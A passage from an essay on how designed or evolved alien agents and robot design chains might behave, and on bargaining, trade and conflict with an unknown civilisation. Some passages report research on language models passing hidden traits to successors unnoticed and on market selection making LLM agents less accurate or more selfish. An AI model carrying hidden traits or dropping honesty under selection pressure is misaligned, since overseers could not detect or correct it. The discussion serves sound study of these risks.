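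Both results assume that all the learners have the same prior. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) simulated chains in which half the learners had a strong bias against a rule of grammar and half had a weak bias in its favour. On average, the learners expected 38 per cent of sentences to follow the rule, but the chains settled at 27 per cent, because the strongly biased learners hardly responded to what they saw, while the others adjusted to it. If different kinds of robot took turns as designers, the kind with the strongest bias could likewise have a disproportionate influence on the others.

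In another simulation, jurors voted one after another, each with a 60 per cent prior belief in the plaintiff's case. They wrongly treated the previous vote as new evidence, and the chance of a vote for the plaintiff rose to 67 per cent. A robot might make the same mistake if it assumed its designer's habits came from some wisdom the robot lacked.

### Chains of people and machines

Experiments with people show that the method of copying affects whether copies become simpler. In one that Kirby describes, he and Monica Tamariz asked people to reproduce an abstract drawing, then gave each person's version to the next. Some people could look at the drawing while they copied it, and others had to draw it from memory. Both kinds of chain accumulated errors, but the drawings made from memory became steadily simpler, while those copied by sight stayed about as complex as the original.

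In another experiment, people learned made-up words for 27 scenes, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements. Each person saw words for only half of the scenes but then had to name all 27, and the next person learned from those names. The first words were random. Over several generations the languages became more regular and easier to learn, although nobody set out to improve them.

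These experiments support the idea that a bias too weak to notice in one person can shape what comes out at the end of a chain. They also suggest that a robot will preserve more of its designer's values if it copies the designer's code than if it has to work out those values from examples. But the participants passed on drawings and words rather than values, and they had no stake in preserving them. A robot that cared about passing on its goals would presumably check whether the robot it built shared them.

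Language models can pass on traits without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins. A designer could therefore inspect everything it taught its successor and still miss a trait it was passing on, in which case *a* would be higher than the designer realised.

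A robot designer might also correct errors that its own makers had missed, but only the errors it noticed, and it would correct them towards its own idea of what a robot should be like.

### When designs compete

In a single line of robots, each of which builds one successor, there is nothing to select between. If some designs produce more successors than others, competition begins to matter as well as copying. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the two. Let z be a robot's trait, w the number of successors it has, and Δz the difference between its successors' trait and its own. The average trait changes from one layer to the next by

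[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)]/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of successors. The covariance measures competition, and is negative if robots with more of the trait have fewer successors. The other term is the average of wΔz, which measures the changes made in copying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 robots are generous and half are grasping. Generous robots have 0.8 successors on average and grasping ones have 1.2. Competition alone would reduce the generous share from 50 to 40 per cent. But if a tenth of the grasping robots' successors turn out generous, this adds 6 percentage points, and the share falls only to 46 per cent. It keeps falling in later layers towards 30 per cent, where the two effects balance.

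If copying were perfect, the share would fall towards zero. Faithful copying protects a goal within one line of robots, but it doesn't stop rival lines from displacing that line.

Competition could start without anyone wanting it. Yampolskiy imagines a "Robot Planet", to which humans send robots that can reproduce and adapt. The humans instruct them to take control of the planet, make it habitable and wait for their masters. The population grows, and after a long time no robot has any direct knowledge of humans, who are remembered only in the robots' religion. A "Robot Darwin" then argues that the robots evolved naturally. The theory has good evidence behind it, because the robots really have been adapting.

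Many layers of competition could bring back traits that a designer had no reason to include. Robots whose designs have survived for a long time should tend to want to survive and to have successors. If they can read each other's settings, those known to refuse low offers may get better ones. If they deal mainly with copies of themselves, they may develop the partial morality of Alger and Weibull's model, but they would have hardly any reason to extend it to us. And if the designs that spread fastest win, the robots may come to resemble Hanson's colonists.

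The evolutionary models therefore become useful again for predicting such robots, although the human example may still be a poor guide. Humans evolved in families, with sexual reproduction and long childhoods, and competition between designs need not recreate any of those conditions.

### Selection among AI agents

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how often variants get copied, and he expects AI systems to meet all three conditions eventually. He thinks competition will then favour selfish systems. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that as long as people choose which systems to copy, the process is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeders can select for tameness. Robots whose makers had gone would have no breeder, so Hendrycks's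 argument is stronger for long design chains that nobody supervises.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes this debate as largely abstract and offers an experiment. Twenty copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved difficult arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. They differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using reworded instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents didn't know the rules of the market and never learned how well they had done.

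Agents in one market paid fines for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Agents in another paid for the length of their answers but not for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Selection in the second market favoured short answers, and the model is usually less accurate when it writes less. Robots that competed on speed could similarly lose their honesty or concern for others if those traits slowed them down.

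This didn't take many layers. In the market that charged for length, about two agents went bankrupt each round, so the population turned over only about two and a half times. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single one of the original twenty.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model may tend to make instructions more elaborate whenever it rewords them, which would be a copying bias that doesn't depend on competition.

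*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on generosity. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, half of the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice as many. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how their partner had treated others, so a good reputation could benefit an agent. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

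Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate and ended up much richer than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than those of GPT-4o agents. The GPT-4o agents grew less trusting over the generations. When agents could pay to punish others, the Claude societies became richer still, but the other two did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model, partly because the first generation's strategies still had an influence after ten generations.

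As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, this experiment can't show whether the changes came from selection or from a bias in how the models wrote new strategies. It also included no outsiders, so it can't show whether agents that learned to be generous to one another would be generous to anyone else.

### What a count of layers can reveal

We will rarely know how faithfully an alien design process copies traits, and after many layers this uncertainty matters more than the exact count. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a single line of robots copies perfectly and a 70 per cent chance that it keeps 90 per cent at each layer. The first designer's expected influence is then

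0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is 93 per cent after one layer, 54 per cent after ten and just over 30 per cent after fifty. It then hardly changes. Learning that there were a thousand layers instead of fifty would give us almost no new information.

A long chain is also some evidence of careful copying. Suppose a careful process has a 99 per cent chance of producing a robot that can build the next one, and a careless process has a 90 per cent chance. After fifty layers, 61 per cent of the careful lines but only 0.5 per cent of the careless ones would still exist, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. However, a process might reliably preserve the ability to build robots while gradually losing kindness, because building robots doesn't require it.

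The aliens may not know how many design layers came before them. Yampolskiy argues that we can never be certain from a finished organism or machine whether it evolved or was designed, though a designer's signature or leftover comments in the code would be strong evidence of design. Comparing robots from different layers, or from lineages that different species started, would help more.

| | One layer | About ten layers | Fifty layers or more | What would suggest it |
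|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying | The designers' goals, as far as they managed to build them in | The same goals, with the same mistakes | The same again | Old and new robots want the same things, and check their goals against an original |
| Biased copying, with a = 0.9 | 90% of the first designers' influence remains | 35% remains | At most 0.5% remains, and the bias of the design process decides the rest | Traits drift steadily even without rivals, and lines from different species grow alike if they use similar methods |
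| Competing designs | Mostly the designers' choices, since competition has hardly begun | A shift towards whatever gets a design copied, which may already be large | Traits like those of evolved agents, such as a will to survive and perhaps loyalty to their own kind | Many rival designs, some of them extinct, with traits that change when the conditions for success change |

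## Making offers to an unknown party

Someone who knew how an alien came to exist would still have to decide what to offer it. Suppose we are the proposer in an ultimatum game with 100 units to divide. A pliable party will accept 5 units or more, a fair-minded one 40 or more, and a tough one 60 or more. We should offer 5, 40 or 60, because any other amount gives away units without getting another type to accept.

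Evolved bargainers probably insist on a minimum share, so suppose that 20 per cent of them are pliable, 70 per cent fair-minded and 10 per cent tough. Designed bargainers are harder to predict. If designers don't bother to make their machines stubborn, 70 per cent might be pliable, 10 per cent fair-minded and 20 per cent tough. If designers build tough machines because opponents give way to them, those figures might be 20, 10 and 70 per cent. All of these numbers are invented. The table shows how many units we would keep on average.

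| Our offer | Evolved party | Machine, if designers ignore toughness | Machine, if designers want toughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | **66.5** | 19 |
| 40 | **54** | 48 | 18 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

We should offer an evolved party 40, since it will accept nine times in ten and leave us with 60. If we learn that the other side is a machine, and think the two guesses about its designers are equally likely, there is a 45 per cent chance that it is pliable, a 10 per cent chance that it is fair-minded and a 45 per cent chance that it is tough. Offering 5 then gets us 42.75 on average, offering 60 gets us 40, and offering 40 gets us only 33. So we should no longer offer 40, but we have little reason to prefer 5 to 60. Finding out what the designers wanted would raise our average to 53.25.

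The low offer is also risky, because the machine would refuse it 55 per cent of the time. If a refusal did us more than 5 units of harm, perhaps because the other side broke off contact, we would do better to offer 60.

If contact continued, we could offer 5 units first and 60 after a refusal. Suppose a reply takes 50 years and both sides discount the future at 2 per cent a year. The 40 units we would keep from the second offer are then worth about 15 today, and the whole plan about 51. But the plan works only if the other side doesn't expect the second offer. A pliable machine that expected it would refuse 5 now, because 60 units in 50 years are worth 22 to it today.

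### Small trades and long delays

Traders who distrust each other often start with small exchanges. Two civilisations might swap a few pages of chemistry before either sends anything more valuable, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. Each can then reciprocate, trading again after a fair exchange and stopping if the other cheats.

To see when this keeps both sides honest, take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual cheating 1 each. A lone cheat gets 5 and its victim nothing. Both sides cooperate until somebody cheats, and after that neither ever cooperates again. If a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

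3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.5.

For people who trade every week, δ is almost 1. Between stars, a reply takes at least twice as many years as the distance in light years, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out. A cheat 25 light years away would keep receiving our messages for 50 years before our retaliation reached it. At 2 per cent a year, δ is

1/1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37,

which is too low. Cheating is worth about 5.6 and cooperating about 4.8. At that discount rate, the threat of retaliation works only up to about 17 light years. At 25 light years, both parties would have to discount at 1.4 per cent or less. Long-lived aliens might well be that patient, but their patience would not stop us from cheating them.

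Making every trade smaller doesn't change this result, because it reduces the reward for honesty as much as the reward for cheating. But starting small leaves room for the trades to grow. If each exchange is worth 35 per cent more than the last, and both sides expect that growth to continue, future trades are valuable enough to make cooperating better than cheating.

Taking turns also helps. Suppose one side gives while the other only receives, and they swap roles in the next round. The giver gets nothing instead of the 1 it would get if both cheated, but a round later it gets 5 instead of 1. This is worthwhile if 4δ is more than 1, so δ only has to be above 0.25. Our two civilisations could trade this way, although they would share 5 units a round instead of 6.

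Another solution is to send a negotiator. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) describe Ronald Bracewell's 1960 proposal to send intelligent probes to other stars, where they could talk to the inhabitants without the delay of interstellar messages. A probe could trade the knowledge it carried and stop as soon as the other side cheated. However, its makers would have to trust its judgement, and Hein and Baxter suggest that it might need orders to hide Earth's location. If the other party noticed this secrecy, it could reasonably suspect that the probe was hiding other things too.

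### The advantage of seeming stubborn

A pliable machine that refuses 5 in the hope of getting 60 is imitating a tough one. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul worked out how far such bluffing can go. The later laboratory experiment reused their title.

The earlier example of a 46-year standoff follows their model. Each side thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the other was committed to never giving in, and a flexible party could expect only 40 per cent of the prize. Now suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the other side is committed, while it still thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that we are.

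The longer a party holds out, the more committed it seems. In this example, a 10 per cent suspicion that a party is committed would become certainty after 23 years, and a 1 per cent suspicion after 46. Abreu and Gul show that the two sides' suspicions of each other must reach certainty at the same moment. Otherwise, one side would already know waiting was pointless while the other still hoped for a concession.

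We therefore have to catch up by conceding at once with a probability of 90 per cent. If we don't concede, the other side's suspicion that we are tough jumps from 1 to 10 per cent, and the two sides are level. A flexible opponent can therefore expect 58 per cent of the prize, although only our belief about it has changed. If we thought that designers usually build tough machines, every machine would gain, including the flexible ones.

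This advantage can disappear when the chance of commitment is very small on both sides. Abreu and Gul found that in that case, if each side might be committed to any of a wide range of demands, the delay vanishes and the split depends on each side's patience. An alien that discounts at 4 per cent a year would get 56 per cent against humans who discount at 5 per cent, the same share as in Rubinstein's quite different model.

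The model assumes the parties can make offers frequently. With 50 years between a message and its reply, they could exchange only a few offers in the time the standoff might last, so we shouldn't rely on the model's exact figures. But a party should still benefit from seeming committed if its opponent has little time to find out whether it really is.

### Deals lost to private information

Bargains can also fail when nobody is committed to anything. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller with one object and a buyer who wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but only how likely the other's possible values are. They proved that if the two ranges of values overlap, no bargaining procedure can produce a sale every time the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises the procedure or one side would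 rather not take part in it.

Suppose a buyer and a seller are each equally likely to value an object at anything from 0 to 100. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two; otherwise, they don't trade. Each side has a reason to exaggerate, so a seller who values the object at 40 asks for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48. They miss a deal that would have created 20 units of value.

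In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better on average. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the sales with the least to gain, so the parties lose only about 16 per cent of the possible value. Making every worthwhile sale happen would require an outside subsidy as large as the average gain from trade.

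The theorem depends on how the parties value money, and its exceptions could matter for aliens. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that parties can trade efficiently despite their secrets if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth strongly affects what they will pay.

Information may be another exception, because a sender keeps its own copy. If both sides know that the receiver's smallest possible gain from a message exceeds the sender's largest possible loss from sending it, their ranges of values don't overlap and any price in between will work. The problem returns if the sender worries about what a stranger might do with the information, since only the sender knows how worried it is.

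Myerson and Satterthwaite also note that the theorem can fail when each side has only a few possible values. If the seller's value is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's is always 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile sale. But if there is even a slight chance of each value in between, some worthwhile sales are lost again. We can't narrow an alien's possible values to a short list, so we should expect to miss some good deals even if both sides bargain sensibly.

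### Mutual fear

A missed sale leaves both sides no worse off, but misunderstanding could also lead to war. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) argues that words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared setting. Learning a wholly unknown language therefore takes interaction, and two civilisations that only exchange signals may never understand each other. Neither can then reassure the other, and each may attack for fear of being attacked first. This is called a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

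An example with invented payoffs shows how two parties that both prefer peace can fall into it. Peace is worth 10 to each. A party that strikes first gets 9 and its victim nothing, and if both strike, each gets 2. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is better when

10p > 9p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

A party that sees more than a one in three chance of attack should therefore strike. If it realises the other side is making the same calculation, it has even more reason to fear an attack.

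This argument relies heavily on the claim about language. Minsky expected aliens to share our arithmetic, which might be enough for exchanging offers. Reassuring the other party is harder, since a hostile party would also say it was peaceful.

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated a strong civilisation that a weaker one might overtake. Selfish strong civilisations, which lost nothing by attacking, always attacked. Mildly benevolent ones, which suffered a tenth as much from attacking as from being destroyed, never attacked if they knew the weaker side was equally benevolent and expected it to act rationally.

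When the benevolent civilisations thought the other side had an even chance of being selfish, they attacked in up to 23 per cent of runs. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the rate is very uncertain. The weaker civilisations, which had hardly ever hidden before, hid in 30 to 50 per cent of runs. Benevolence may therefore fail to keep the peace if the other side can't recognise it.

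In this simulation, attacks arrived instantly and always destroyed a weaker target. Real attackers would have to worry that the target might grow stronger before the weapon arrived, or that survivors might retaliate. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) draws on the history of nuclear deterrence to argue that rational civilisations should avoid unprovoked attacks, because they could rarely be sure of success. But he warns that other civilisations might see the ability to travel between stars as a threat on its own.

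Other civilisations might also prevent an attack. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that if we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more we hadn't seen. Since the known one had survived among them, something might be discouraging attacks. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect the other to strike, and they would avoid the trap.

But hidden neighbours could also make contact more dangerous. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) distinguishes models with only two civilisations from models in which unknown others may strike anyone who reveals a position. In one model it describes, revealing both sides' positions would get both destroyed, so each side could deter the other by threatening to reveal them, much as nuclear powers deter each other.

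Transmitting may be worthwhile despite the danger. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models a galaxy in which some societies want to talk and others want to exploit us. It finds that we should transmit about half as often if the risk doubles. The best rate could be very low, but with so many stars to contact, it would still justify some transmissions.

### Checking an alien's program

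Fear would matter less if one side could prove it was harmless. Hein and Baxter imagine that aliens send us a program and a less capable machine of ours has to decide whether it is safe to run. They argue that our machine can't, in general, prove that such a program is safe.

Their argument uses Löb's theorem, the result that makes it hard for a robot to prove its successors safe. If our machine could prove that any proof it found of the alien program's safety would be correct, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that the program was safe. Hein and Baxter assume that a machine must be at least as powerful as any program it checks, so a weaker machine can't prove the program safe. It therefore can't prove that any safety proof it found would be correct, either.

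That assumption is too strong. A poor chess player can't predict what a champion program will do, but might well be able to prove from its code that it makes only legal moves. The aliens could also send a proof along with their program, and checking a proof usually takes much less ability than finding one. Hein and Baxter describe their argument as a limited formal case and mention several proposed remedies.

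The player who had proved that the program made only legal moves would still lose. A proof covers only the property that someone specified, and we might not be able to specify everything that "safe" should mean. Even a safe program would not show that its senders were safe, since they might run something quite different at home. Not running the program would protect us from it, but would not make its senders any easier to trust.

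### Peace without shared values

Hein and Baxter also think an encounter would very likely not be cooperative, because two minds from different worlds would almost never have the same goals. In the mathematical framework they use, agents cooperate fully only if their goals are identical. Bargaining doesn't require identical goals, though. Bill and Jack could trade a ball for a pen because they valued the two objects differently.

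Hanson goes further in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful machines with the wrong values would be disastrous. Hanson argues that people worry too much about whether strangers share their values. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, but people have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which also work between strangers. The other side only has to speak a language we can translate and know what behaviour to expect. Preventing large-scale war and theft depends much more on commitments and monitoring others than on empathy.

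He adds that similar values can cause conflict. Our richer neighbours will outbid us for houses by the sea if they want them too, but not if they prefer the mountains. An alien that wanted nothing humans want could therefore be a safer neighbour than one with human tastes, as long as its goals didn't require the same resources.

Hanson recommends living among strangers, so that many alliances include members of both groups, and keeping peace with them through the same institutions we use among ourselves. Neither is possible between civilisations linked only by radio. They would have no common courts, and each would learn what the other had done only years later. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis would add that we may not be able to translate the other side's language. These are reasons not to rely on institutions at first contact, but they don't show that shared values would be easier to establish.

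A more serious objection is that a treaty protects the weaker side only if the stronger one has a reason to keep it. Suppose trade with us is worth 30 units a year to an alien civilisation, and conquering us would bring it 100 but use up 80. It would gain only 20 by conquest, so it would rather trade. If our defences weakened and conquest used up only 60, it would gain 40. We could still keep the peace by offering it trade worth more than 40, so moderate inequality would worsen our deal before it led to war. But if conquest used up almost nothing, we might have nothing valuable enough to offer.

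Hanson's own example of horses illustrates the danger. When cars replaced them, most horses could not earn enough to pay for their keep. He thinks people in a similar position could survive on modest savings if their property rights were secure. Horses had no property rights, and a much weaker civilisation's rights would depend on whether the stronger one was willing to respect them.

Distance may make civilisations more equal in power. Rob Wiblin, writing for the organisation 80,000 Hours, explains AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of war between civilisations that each control a galaxy. A missile travelling between neighbouring galaxies at 90 per cent of the speed of light could give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and pushing it off course would take far less energy than launching it. Lasers arrive without warning, but they can't reliably hit targets that move unpredictably.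 Millidge concludes that conquering a prepared civilisation would rarely be worthwhile, so even an attacker that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by staying at home.

Humans don't yet have this protection, because nearly all of us live on one planet with a predictable orbit. Wiblin thinks we could almost certainly put backups of our civilisation into scattered orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. In that time, we could exchange only about 20 rounds of messages with a civilisation 25 light years away.
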